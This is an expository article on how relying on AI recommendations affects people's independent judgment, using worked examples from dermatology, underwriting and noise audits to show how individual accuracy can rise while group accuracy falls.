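# Measuring loss of independent judgment from reliance on AI recommendations

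## What independent judgment means when an AI gives advice

People in many jobs now see an AI's recommendation when they make a decision. A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole beside a program's label, malignant or benign, and a loan officer reads an application beside a predicted chance of default. The person still makes the final decision. Their judgment is independent if they reach it from their own evidence and reasoning, but this is hard to tell from outside. People's decisions tend to move towards the AI's output, and when the AI is good, average error falls and colleagues' decisions become more consistent. Doctors who accepted every label without looking at the photographs would show the same gains, possibly larger ones.

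The worry is older than present-day AI. Researchers who studied people working with automated systems used the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite a 1997 scheme by Parasuraman and Riley that distinguishes misuse (relying on a machine too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that giving a person the final say after the AI's recommendation preserves their authority but can weaken their ability to use it.

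### First opinion, recommendation, final decision

The standard experiment comes from psychological research on how people take advice from other people. One person, the judge, makes the decision, and another, the advisor, only recommends. From about 2020, many studies gave the advisor's role to an AI. The person looks at a case and records a first opinion, then sees the AI's recommendation and records a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used this order. Showing the recommendation together with the case is quicker but leaves no first opinion to compare with the final decision. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), collecting a first opinion also lets researchers calculate how well someone could have done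 by combining their own information with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare the actual decisions with that result.

For a question with two possible answers, a person's first opinion and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong. That makes four combinations, and in each the person's final decision can agree or disagree with the AI's advice.

| First opinion | AI | Final decision goes with the AI | Final decision goes against the AI |
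|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer, reliance unknown | Person abandons a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong answer, reliance unknown | Person corrects an error that the AI shared |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first opinion matches the AI's advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on it. Only cases where the two differ are informative about reliance, and these made up only about a third of cases across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

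Researchers score the bottom row in different ways. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scheme that counts a shared wrong answer as over-reliance, and a newer one, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, that leaves it out. The newer scheme seems right for present purposes, since someone who had already picked the wrong answer has not followed anybody to it. (The recommendation may still have done harm, by reassuring a person who would otherwise have looked again.)

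The table also has no category for people who have not made up their minds, and AI advice seems to make such people rare. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with nothing extra at stake withheld judgment on about 32% of answers without AI advice and about 2% with it. Scoring first opinions only as right or wrong would miss that change.

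### Three senses of independence

"Independent" has at least three meanings in this literature, and people slide between them.

In the statistical sense, a person's judgment is independent when their errors are uncorrelated with the AI's and with their colleagues', given the truth. The condition "given the truth" is needed because accurate people tend to agree even when neither influences the other. Suppose half of all the photographs show a malignant mole, and two dermatologists who have never met each classify 80% of malignant moles and 80% of benign moles correctly. Once the first has answered "malignant", the chance that the second gives the same answer rises from 50% to 68%, because the mole probably is malignant. This rise should not count as dependence. Among malignant moles alone, the second dermatologist answers "malignant" 80% of the time, whatever the first one wrote. In symbols,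 with x for the truth and d1 and d2 for the two decisions, P(d1 and d2 | x) = P(d1 | x) × P(d2 | x). For two-way answers, this is the same as zero correlation given the truth; for numerical estimates, zero correlation is the weaker condition.

This is the sense of independence that matters for groups, and it comes from work on the wisdom of crowds. Francis Galton's 1907 article "Vox populi" reported how close a fairground crowd's combined guess came to the weight of an ox. Condorcet's much older jury theorem gives a reason to expect such results. If each voter is more often right than wrong, and the votes are independent given the truth, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call such theorems the technical core of wisdom-of-crowds arguments. The same concern about independence now extends to AI models'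 own errors, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines correlated AI forecasts.

People's judgments can fail the statistical test of independence even when they haven't influenced each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who never speak to each other but all become more lenient in sunny weather, so their verdicts lean the same way. Something similar happens between people and machines. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and a first person disagreed with it. A second person, who had seen neither answer, agreed with the AI slightly more than half the time, presumably because some cases mislead both people and AI.

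Causal independence means that the decision would have been the same without the AI. Nobody can observe both versions of a decision, so the person's first opinion, recorded before they see the AI's advice, serves as an estimate of what they would have decided without it. This estimate is reasonable but flawed, because people can change their minds on a second look even without advice, and they may not try very hard at first if they know the AI's answer is coming. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a longer-term problem, a stage where a belief that came from an AI has settled in among the person's other beliefs and the person holds it as their own. A first opinion recorded before today's recommendation may therefore still reflect a year of earlier ones.

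In the capacity sense, independent judgment is a person's ability to decide well without the AI, rather than a property of any one decision. "Well" needs a standard, such as the person's own accuracy before the AI arrived or the pass mark for the job. Good work done with the AI does not establish that they have this ability. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether clinicians who routinely review AI-suggested diagnoses, and perform well while doing so, are still building the diagnostic reasoning that unassisted practice would have required.

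### Four hard cases

A dermatologist examines a mole that an AI has correctly labelled malignant, and she writes "malignant". She might have reached that diagnosis in at least four ways.

A clinician may agree with an AI's label for a mole after working through the evidence herself. She examines the border and colour and rules out harmless explanations. If she would have reached the same answer without the label, her decision is causally independent. If she had missed an irregular edge and noticed it only because the label prompted her to look again, she has lost causal independence on this mole, but that loss is not a problem.

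The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that a second opinion that matches the first adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If an AI labels 90% of malignant moles and 20% of benign ones "malignant", the label multiplies the odds of malignancy by 4.5. If a dermatologist then confirms 95% of the correct "malignant" labels and 50% of the false ones, her agreement multiplies the odds by a further 1.9, to about 8.6 times the original odds. She isn't fully independent of the AI in the statistical sense, since she confirms half of its false alarms, but she is independent enough to be useful. Real people may be less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion makes people scrutinise its reasoning less.

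The dermatologist might instead have copied the AI's label without looking. The patient is no worse off in this case, but a copier agrees with every label, correct or false, so her agreement multiplies the odds that a label is correct by exactly 1, leaving them unchanged. Goldman's argument also covers partial copying. If a dermatologist goes along with a random 40% of the AI's "malignant" labels, right or wrong, her agreement still multiplies the odds by 1. *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. There may be exceptions, since a follower who chose her leader carefully gives some evidence that the leader is good. But where the AI's error rates are already known, her choice adds no further evidence, and the clinic has only one independent reading even if it believes it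 has two.

The copier's case also reveals a gap in the causal sense of independence. If she would have examined the mole and written "malignant" without the AI, her decision counts as causally independent even though she copied the label and never judged the mole herself. Researchers can test what she would have written if the label had been wrong by using a planted error, a recommendation they deliberately make wrong to see whether the person notices.

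A dermatologist might knowingly defer to an AI classifier because it is better than she is at diagnosing moles. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) adopts a distinction between cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task but keeps control of the overall reasoning, and what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, where someone takes the AI's output as their own answer with minimal scrutiny. A dermatologist who just copies the classifier's answers has surrendered, while one who has read the validation studies and relies on it as she would on a thermometer has offloaded, and there is a respectable argument that she should. Suppose she is right on 80% of moles and the AI on 90%. If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, she will be right on about 85%. She can beat 90% only if she is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrides it.

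Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes this argument seriously and still rejects its strong form, on which the AI's output simply replaces the person's own reasons. In his view a proven system deserves deference by default, and the person should withhold or revisit it under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain where the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
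- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems would easily earn even this conditional deference.

The knowing deferrer gives up statistical and causal independence on most cases but keeps her capacity for independent judgment. This can be good for her own patient. It looks worse if she is supposed to be a check on the AI, or if every dermatologist in the country defers to the same program in this way. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when most members of a group follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. Whether the loss of independence matters depends on what her decision is for, and a measure that ignores this will count sensible deference as a failure.

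Finally, she might defer because she can no longer do the task, in which case she has lost all three kinds of independence. Her decisions ordinarily look the same as the knowing deferrer's, and differ only when the system is down, wrong, or used on a kind of mole it was never tested on. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other. For example, she could follow a flawless AI for ten years without ever over-relying on it and still lose the ability to read a mole.

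Losing a skill to a tool sometimes does little harm. Calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, but that is a narrow skill and calculators are very reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that such losses are less concerning. They worry more about large language models, which are less reliable and affect broad abilities such as critical reasoning. The dermatologist has a more specific problem, because Lange's case for deferring assumes a person who can notice when to stop, and she needs at least some of her lost skill to do that. Her deference may have been reasonable when she began, but it is much less justified if she can no longer tell when to stop.

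### Convergence, over-reliance and homogenisation

Suppose three appraisers value a house at £200,000, £240,000 and £300,000. They then see an AI's estimate of £250,000 and each move halfway towards it, so their final figures are £225,000, £245,000 and £275,000. Convergence is this movement of people's decisions towards the AI's output, and so towards one another, regardless of who was right.

Over-reliance means following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong. It describes behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and someone can distrust a system and still follow it. Suppose the house sells for £300,000. The third appraiser had the right value but lowered it by £25,000 towards a recommendation that was £50,000 too low. Numerical estimates can be more or less wrong, but his is a clear case of over-reliance because the AI was further from the sale price than he was. His two colleagues improved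 their estimates by following the same recommendation. The average error across the three falls slightly, from about £53,000 to £52,000, so an accuracy report would show a small improvement.

Homogenisation is growing similarity among the outputs of different people or institutions, whatever the cause. A shared textbook can produce it without AI. Convergence need not produce it, since two lenders using different AI systems could each converge on their own system's recommendations and remain as far apart as before. A bank supervisor who finds that ten lenders are refusing more and more of the same applicants has found homogenisation. To call it convergence, she would need to know what the loan officers thought before they saw the AI's output, and to call it over-reliance, she would also need to know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

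## How individual accuracy can rise while group accuracy falls

Some decisions rest on several people's judgments of the same case. An insurer might ask ten underwriters what a warehouse fire will cost and average their answers, or a hospital might have five doctors vote on a diagnosis. In groups like these, an AI can make every member more accurate and the group less accurate. The argument has four premises:

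1. The AI is more accurate than the typical member of the group.
2. Members who see its output move towards it.
3. Their employer scores performance person by person.
4. A group beats its members because their separate errors partly cancel, and an error that they all take from the same AI does not cancel.

If all four conditions hold, individual scores go up and, depending on the numbers, the pooled judgment may get worse without anybody noticing.

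### Ten underwriters

Suppose ten underwriters estimate the same loss, in thousands of pounds. None tends to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Each error has a variance (expected squared error) of 400, so a typical estimate is off by about £20,000. The AI's error is independent of theirs and has a variance of 100, so its estimate is typically off by about £10,000.

Averaging ten independent estimates divides the squared error by ten, so the unaided group has a squared error of 40. The AI is much more accurate than any one underwriter but less accurate than the average of all ten.

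Now each underwriter sees the AI's estimate and averages it with their own first opinion, giving the AI's estimate weight w. One person's expected squared error is then 100w² + 400(1 − w)². The best weight is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, which reduces the error from 400 to 64 + 16 = 80. The 64 comes from the AI's error and the 16 from the person's own.

The insurer averages the ten final figures. The personal errors are still independent, so averaging cuts their contribution to the squared error from 16 to 1.6. But all ten figures contain the same error from the AI, so averaging doesn't reduce its contribution of 64. The group's squared error is now 65.6, up from 40. Hiring more underwriters would barely help, since the error can never fall below 64.

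The insurer could have used the same information better by averaging the ten first opinions and then combining that average with the AI's estimate once. The average of the first opinions has an error variance of 40, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 40/(40 + 100), or about 0.286, and the squared error falls to 28.6.

| How the insurer gets its figure | Squared error of each person's estimate | Squared error of the group's figure |
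|---|---|---|
| Average of ten first opinions | 400 | 40 |
| Average of ten final figures, each with weight 0.8 on the AI | 80 | 65.6 |
| Average of ten first opinions, with the AI added once at weight 0.286 | 400 | 28.6 |

In this example, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 makes each person's own estimate as accurate as possible, but that weight is far too high if the person's estimate will be averaged with nine others. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes the same problem, in which the AI's forecast can end up overrepresented in the experts' average because it is valuable to each expert.

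The underwriters could fix this themselves if each gave the AI a weight of only 0.286. The group's error would then be 28.6, but each person's error would rise from 80 to about 212, and an employer who scores people individually would give them lower ratings.

Whether the group loses accuracy also depends on its size. With five or fewer underwriters, following the AI at a weight of 0.8 improves both the group's average and each person's estimate. With six, it doesn't change the accuracy of the group's average, and with seven or more, it makes that average less accurate.

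### Objections to the premises

Comparing the AI with a typical person does not show whether it will harm the group. If the AI were only as accurate as a single underwriter, with an error variance of 400, each person's best weight on it would be 0.5. Individual error would fall to 200, but group error would rise to 110, which is worse than with the better AI. If the AI's error variance were below 50, the group would gain even if each person gave the AI the weight that was best for them individually. The harm therefore comes from an AI that is accurate enough to help individuals but not accurate enough to help the group. The argument weakens as AI systems improve, provided that the people do not change.

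People may also move less than the example assumes. The ten underwriters do better with the AI than without it as long as they give it a weight below about 0.57. An underwriter who moves only 30% of the way towards the AI looks stubborn and loses a good deal of individual accuracy, but ten such underwriters would be almost ideal as a group. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* allows for experts who give the AI too little weight or too much. Real people presumably vary the weight from case to case. If they stay closer to their own judgment mainly when they know something the AI doesn't, the group loses less.

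An employer can check the accuracy of the group's estimate as well as each individual's. For example, an insurer that already averages its underwriters' estimates can compare the average with the eventual loss, using the same claims data. This only helps where somebody calculates a group estimate.

The most damaging objection concerns independence. The unaided group's error of 40 depends on the underwriters making completely unrelated mistakes, and colleagues rarely do, since they tend to have had the same training and use the same price lists. Suppose the correlation between any two underwriters' errors is 0.3. The unaided group's squared error is then 148, and following the AI at a weight of 0.8 brings it down to about 70. A correlation of just 0.08 is enough to make the AI's effect on this group helpful instead of harmful. (Pooling the first opinions and adding the AI once would still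 be better, at about 60 when the correlation is 0.3.)

### When lost diversity matters

When AI advice makes the members of a crowd more alike, the crowd doesn't always become less wise. The Diversity Prediction Theorem, an algebraic result, shows when it does. People often say that the loss of diversity is enough. For example, *Beware the Borgs* (2025), Purdue University's account of a lecture by the management scholar Alok Gupta, says that homogenised thought reduces diversity and therefore weakens the wisdom of crowds.

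Let y be the true value, x₁ to xₙ the members' estimates, and c their average. Then

(c − y)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

Group error equals average individual error minus diversity, where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, c. This follows from writing each error xᵢ − y as (xᵢ − c) + (c − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The theorem holds for any set of numbers, however they were produced, but it applies only to averages and squared errors, so a majority vote needs separate treatment.

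A loss of diversity therefore raises group error only if diversity falls by more than average individual error does. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes this as a race between individual accuracy and diversity.

When the three house appraisers each moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, their diversity fell by three quarters, from 1,689 to 422 in squared thousands of pounds. Their average individual error fell by a larger amount, from 4,533 to 3,092, so the error of the group's average fell slightly, from 2,844 to 2,669. For the ten underwriters, average individual error fell by 320 but diversity fell by 345.6, so the error of the group's average rose by 25.6.

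Atwell and Twyman's own experiments show that diversity and group accuracy can be only loosely connected. In December 2021 they asked 947 Americans to predict the next inflation figure no more than two days before its release. One group had no help, another got a randomly chosen decision aid, a third chose one aid, and a fourth chose as many as they liked. The aids were a statistical model's forecast, a Federal Reserve summary of economic conditions, and a chart of price trends for food, energy and other goods. The actual figure was 6.8%. In the table below, diversity is individual error minus group error.

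| What people saw | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 13.44 | 10.69 | 2.75 |
| One aid, picked at random | 34.93 | 31.46 | 3.47 |
| One aid of their choice | 22.53 | 21.15 | 1.38 |
| One or more aids of their choice | 15.38 | 14.37 | 1.01 |

In the inflation study, randomly assigned aids tripled diversity and made the group less accurate. When people could choose their aids, diversity and group error were both lower than with random assignment. Atwell and Twyman call this benefit of choice "metawisdom" and attribute it to people making different errors with different aids. But in this study the gain over random assignment came with less diversity, and part of it only reversed the loss of accuracy that random assignment had caused.

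The 91 people who received the Federal Reserve summary most closely resemble a group that shares one good AI. Their diversity was only 1.44, about an eighth of what it was without any aid, and their group squared error was 0.04. With an aid that good, losing most of the diversity did not make the group less accurate.

The second experiment, in which 1,298 people estimated the number of sweets in a bowl of 488, supports the objection about independence. The 100 people without an aid guessed 313 on average. The squared error of that average was 43% of the average individual's, but it would have been about 1% if their errors had been independent. Most people had underestimated, and averaging could not remove this shared error. Aids helped here because they corrected it. Group squared error was 1,508 among people who chose a single aid, compared with 30,685 among people without one, even though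 the guesses made without an aid were more diverse.

### Image classification with an AI's help

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied AI advice directly, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. Their concern was "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. They found that people with AI advice gave more similar answers and were more accurate individually, but had less of this knowledge. In crowds simulated from the experimental data, people with AI advice did far worse than people without it. (The Borgs of the title are cyborgs from *Star Trek* that perform well individually and have no individuality.)

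Fügener, Walzner and Gupta reused the experimental data in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans* and described how they were collected. In August 2019, 458 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, sorted the same 100 images into ten classes, such as "Swiss mountain dog". There were 146 who worked alone, 160 who saw the answer of an image classifier called Inception v3, and 152 who also saw how certain the classifier was. The classifier was right on 77 of the images. The experiment compared separate groups of people, rather than people's first opinions with their final decisions. The gains reported in the later paper imply that a person working alone was right on about 68% of images, and a person with advice on about 80%.

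The later paper also has a simple model of how advice works. Let p be a person's chance of being right alone and a the AI's chance of being right. Let r be the chance that a person who is wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and s the chance that a person who is right switches to the AI's wrong one. Accuracy with advice is then

a[p + r(1 − p)] + (1 − a)[p − sp]

and advice helps whenever a·r·(1 − p) is larger than (1 − a)·s·p. Put in p = 0.68 and a = 0.77, and suppose that people can't tell good advice from bad at all, so that r and s are both 0.5. Their accuracy still rises, to about 72.5%. But a person working alone would have been right on nearly 16 of the 23 images that the AI got wrong, and with advice that falls to about 8. (The formula assumes that images which are hard for the AI are no harder for people.) On those 23 images a right answer can come only from a person, so a crowd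 loses there exactly what the AI cannot supply.

For the crowds, the later paper drew people from the experiment in groups of one to ten and fitted straight lines relating their accuracy to the AI's certainty score for each image. The lines give these figures:

| AI's certainty score | One person alone | One person with advice | Ten people alone | Ten people with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 61% | 83% | 62% |
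| 0.7 | 66% | 76% | 86% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 91% | 89% | 95% |

When the AI's score is 0.5, going from one person to ten raises accuracy by 23 percentage points without advice, but by less than one point with it. A single person does better with advice once the score passes about 0.47, but a group of ten does so only above about 0.81. Between those two scores, advice helps each person and hurts the group, as it did with the underwriters. Over the whole set of images, though, groups of ten are only about two to four points more accurate without advice. The 2021 paper's description of crowds with advice as "far less effective" fits the harder images much better than the average one.

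The results for people who also saw the AI's certainty are a further reason to test groups as well as individuals. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta concluded that showing the certainty made almost no difference to accuracy, which is true for individuals. At a score of 0.5, one person is right on about 61% of images either way. But according to the paper's fitted lines, a group of ten is right on about 69% if its members saw the certainty and 62% if they saw only the AI's answer. Seeing the certainty seems to have kept enough people from following the AI on doubtful images to change the group's answer.

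These participants were online workers sorting photographs with a classifier that is weak by present standards, so the exact scores shouldn't be applied to other settings. A study of forecasting with chatbots had a different result. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) found that people assisted by a frontier language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than people assisted by a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. They also tested whether the assistants made the group less accurate by reducing the diversity of its forecasts, and their data did not consistently support that. One possible reason is that people ask a chatbot different things and get different answers, so they share less of its error than people who all see the same label.

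### Keeping what people know

Fügener and colleagues propose personalising the advice as a remedy, and they report that this works well for both individuals and crowds. In Discovery at Carlson's *Smarts, Artificial and Human*, Gupta, a co-author, describes a system that tracks a person's decisions and adjusts the level of advice to suit them. For example, someone who is good at recognising dogs but bad at recognising birds might get less advice on dogs. This would presumably help a crowd because different people would keep their own answers on different images.

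In theory, giving people different AIs would reduce the group's error further. If each of the ten underwriters had a separate AI with an error variance of 100, and the AIs' errors were independent, the group's squared error would be 8. The errors of real AI systems are unlikely to be close to independent.

An organisation that keeps people's first opinions does not need to change the advice. The method in *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* starts from the average of the AI-assisted forecasts and moves it towards or away from the average first forecast. Moving the underwriters' assisted average about 64% of the way back to their average first opinion gives the ideal error of 28.6. In three laboratory experiments, the method was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and in many cases more accurate.

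Without first opinions, it is harder to separate what only one person knows from what everyone knows. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that no weighted average can do this, because any weight on a person's forecast applies to both kinds of information. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) instead uses two answers from each judge, an estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates. The prediction gives a clue to how much of the judge's own estimate rests on shared information.

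A group can also include an AI as a member. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on simulated panels that combined diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models for more than 2,100 short case descriptions. The mixed panels were more accurate than panels of only people or only AI models.

### Cases with one judge

A fall in group accuracy doesn't matter when only one person judges each case. If a single dermatologist looks at a patient's mole, there are no other opinions to average. If one underwriter settled each claim, the relevant change would be the fall from 400 to 80, and the AI would be a plain improvement. Many professional decisions are made by one person, including those on most loan applications and most school marks.

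A second opinion turns one judge into a group of two, but that is too small for the problem to appear in the underwriters' example. Two unaided underwriters have a squared error of 200 when averaged, and two who follow the AI have 72. (Whether the second person can still catch the AI's mistakes is another matter.)

There is one exception. Suppose each of the ten underwriters prices a different building, and the insurer bears the total. If the AI's errors are unrelated from building to building, they partly cancel in the total, and the insurer gains from every improvement in individual accuracy. But if the AI has, say, the wrong flood risk for the whole region, the same error goes into all ten prices. The squared error of the total is then 6,560, compared with 4,000 without the AI's figures, even though each price is more accurate.

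## Why measures of variance miss the loss

Organisations that worry about unreliable judgment often measure its variance, and they usually take a fall as good news. For an insurer, variance could mean two things. One is spread, the variance of different people's judgments of the same case, such as ten underwriters' estimates for one warehouse fire. Spread tends to fall when people follow an AI, whether or not the AI is any good. The other is the variance of total losses, which is how much the insurer's overall result moves from one quarter to the next. This can rise when people share an AI's errors, but the rise won't appear in the insurer's records until the AI has had a bad period.

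### What happens to spread

Each of the ten underwriters starts with an error variance of 400 and moves 80% of the way towards the AI's estimate. The AI's share is the same in all ten final figures, so it cannot make them differ. They differ only in the 20% that each person keeps of their own first opinion, which gives a spread of 0.2² × 400 = 16. (The diversity in the Diversity Prediction Theorem is the same quantity with a divisor of ten instead of nine. It falls from 360 to 14.4.)

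If everyone gives the AI a weight of w, the spread is 400(1 − w)², regardless of the AI's accuracy. If everyone copies the AI, w is 1 and the spread is zero, even if the AI has an error variance of 900 and copying it more than doubles each person's squared error. Copying a program that valued every fire at £50,000 would also bring the spread down to zero.

### The noise audit

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that organisations pay far too little attention to noise, which they define as spread among judgments that ought to agree. To measure it, they recommend a noise audit, in which an organisation has many people judge the same case separately and compares their answers.

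strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports what such an audit found at an insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%, and the median difference between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims was 43%. The three authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. One executive put the insurer's yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both the customers it lost through high quotes and the losses on policies it had priced too low.

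A noise audit does not require anyone to know the right price. This makes it inexpensive and usable on questions that nobody can answer yet, but it also makes copying look like improvement. Suppose the insurer gave its underwriters an AI and each of them moved 80% of the way towards its price. Every gap between two underwriters would shrink to a fifth of its size. If the AI's prices were about as high on average as theirs, the median difference would fall from 55% to about 11%, close to what the executives had originally expected. The insurer could conclude that it had solved its noise problem, but the median difference would fall just as far if the AI could not distinguish high risks from low ones.

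### Bias, noise and what falls between them

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, gives its central equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

System noise has two components, whose squares add up: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise comes from consistent differences between judges, such as when one oncologist always marks out a larger area for radiation than her colleagues do. Pattern noise comes from differences in how judges respond to particular cases, and it includes the effects of temporary causes such as tiredness. Following an AI at a weight of 0.8 cuts each kind of noise to a fifth, whatever its cause. This shrinks a tired underwriter's error, but also the correct adjustment made by the only underwriter who knew that the warehouse stored paint.

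The equation suggests that if noise falls because people share an AI's error, that error should show up as bias, so a careful insurer would check for bias as a safeguard. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Kahneman defines bias as the average error. Sibony accepts that algorithms may remove noise while adding bias, and his answer is to make sure the algorithms aren't biased.

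That works for an AI that always prices too low. The underwriters' AI has no such tendency. It is too high on one claim and too low on the next, by about £10,000 either way, and over hundreds of claims its average error is close to zero. On any single claim, though, all ten underwriters share most of its error. Splitting the squared error into three parts makes this visible:

| | Average error over all claims, squared | Shared error that varies from claim to claim | Spread | Total |
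|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the AI | 0 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Everyone copies the AI | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An insurer that checks the AI for average bias and its staff for noise will find the middle row's values of 0 for bias and 16 for noise, and will miss four fifths of the remaining error. The equation is correct if the insurer calculates bias separately for each claim, but that requires known outcomes, which a noise audit does not need.

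Kahneman and Sibony insist that a noise audit works only if people judge independently, so they would object that measuring spread while people can see an AI's recommendation is not a proper audit. In Sibony's example, three colleagues forecast inflation. If each writes down a figure alone, the figures will differ widely, but if the boss speaks first, the others drift towards her answer. An AI's recommendation on every screen has much the same effect. The objection is right, and an insurer that hides the AI during the audit will get a fair measure of its people's own noise. But the insurer also wants to know how consistent its actual prices are, and those come from people who do see the AI. It can reasonably collect both figures, as long as nobody takes a low spread in AI-assisted work as a sign of good judgment.

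### Reasoning to the same answer and copying it

Ten fire investigators consider whether a fire was arson. Each is right 80% of the time, and all ten conclude that it was. If they worked independently, each conclusion multiplies the odds of arson by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and together they multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If they all copied an AI that is also right 80% of the time, the ten conclusions together multiply the odds by 4. The spread is zero either way. (Real investigators share training and evidence, so a million is far too high, but any real checking of their own would take the figure above 4.)

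For yes-or-no decisions like this one, spread sometimes does give a warning. Suppose eight doctors on a panel of ten have the right diagnosis, and then all ten see an AI's wrong one. If three of the eight switch, the panel splits five to five, the maximum disagreement. If six switch, two are right and eight are wrong, so the panel disagrees as much as it did before. If all eight switch, the panel is unanimous. Past the even split, the warning therefore gets weaker as over-reliance gets worse.

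A pilot study in *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found the milder version. People predicting criminal risk received advice that was right only 58% of the time, and it had no significant effect on consistency. The advice increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, typically where people had started out right and wrong advice led some of them to change their answers.

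The main experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used better advice. They asked 643 Americans to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. People who reviewed them without help became neither significantly more accurate nor significantly more consistent. Those who saw a statistical model's predictions during the review moved their estimates about $105,000 closer to the listing prices on average, and about $122,000 closer to the average estimate. The researchers had expected the gain in consistency, because a program that steers people towards its advice will "trivially" make them more consistent. The comparison with listing prices was therefore needed to show that moving towards the advice made people more accurate.

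In another version, the program showed people no prices. It picked out pairs of apartments that a person had ranked differently from most people and prompted them to look again, so they had to work out any new price themselves. Their error fell by about $33,000 and their distance from the average estimate by about $26,000. Showing people the price reduced error 3.2 times as much and distance from the average 4.6 times as much, so its advantage was larger for consistency than for accuracy.

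Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested what happens when people receive the same error instead of different ones. In groups of four, 600 people estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Every round, they saw a thermometer that was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw each other's previous estimates. In some groups, the program altered these estimates by up to five units, separately for each viewer. In other groups, it altered each estimate once before showing it to anyone, so several people could see the same wrong number.

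The alterations were equally large in both kinds of group, but the groups with shared alterations spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong temperature, which Salahshour and colleagues call "consensus on error". People in these groups did not follow each other more strongly. In a group of four, separate alterations largely cancel, while shared ones leave three times as much variance in what the group as a whole receives. The participants heard from each other and had no AI advice, so the experiment supports only the general point about shared errors. The researchers could identify consensus on error only because they knew the true temperature, since spread alone does not distinguish a group clustered around the wrong value from one clustered around the right value.

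### Where less noise is a real gain

Noise is still a problem. According to strategy+business, an American heroin dealer can get anything from one to ten years in prison depending on the judge, and some radiologists miss no breast cancers on mammograms while others miss more than half. Courts and insurers should speak with "one voice", according to an article in The Conversation on Kahneman's work. A defendant can fairly complain if the sentence depends on which judge was on duty, and reducing the spread among judges reduces the grounds for that complaint even if the average sentence stays the same.

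The gain from reducing variance doesn't depend on AI. After the United States introduced mandatory sentencing ranges under a 1984 law, sentences varied significantly less, and after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, the disparity doubled. Judges who stay within a mandatory range give up some independent judgment, and many people would think that worthwhile. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss seven objections to reducing noise and still conclude that it is worthwhile and even urgent.

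Shared errors can also be easier to fix, though someone has to discover them first. An insurer that finds its AI underprices flood risk can correct every price at once, whereas ten underwriters who each make a different mistake have to be corrected separately.

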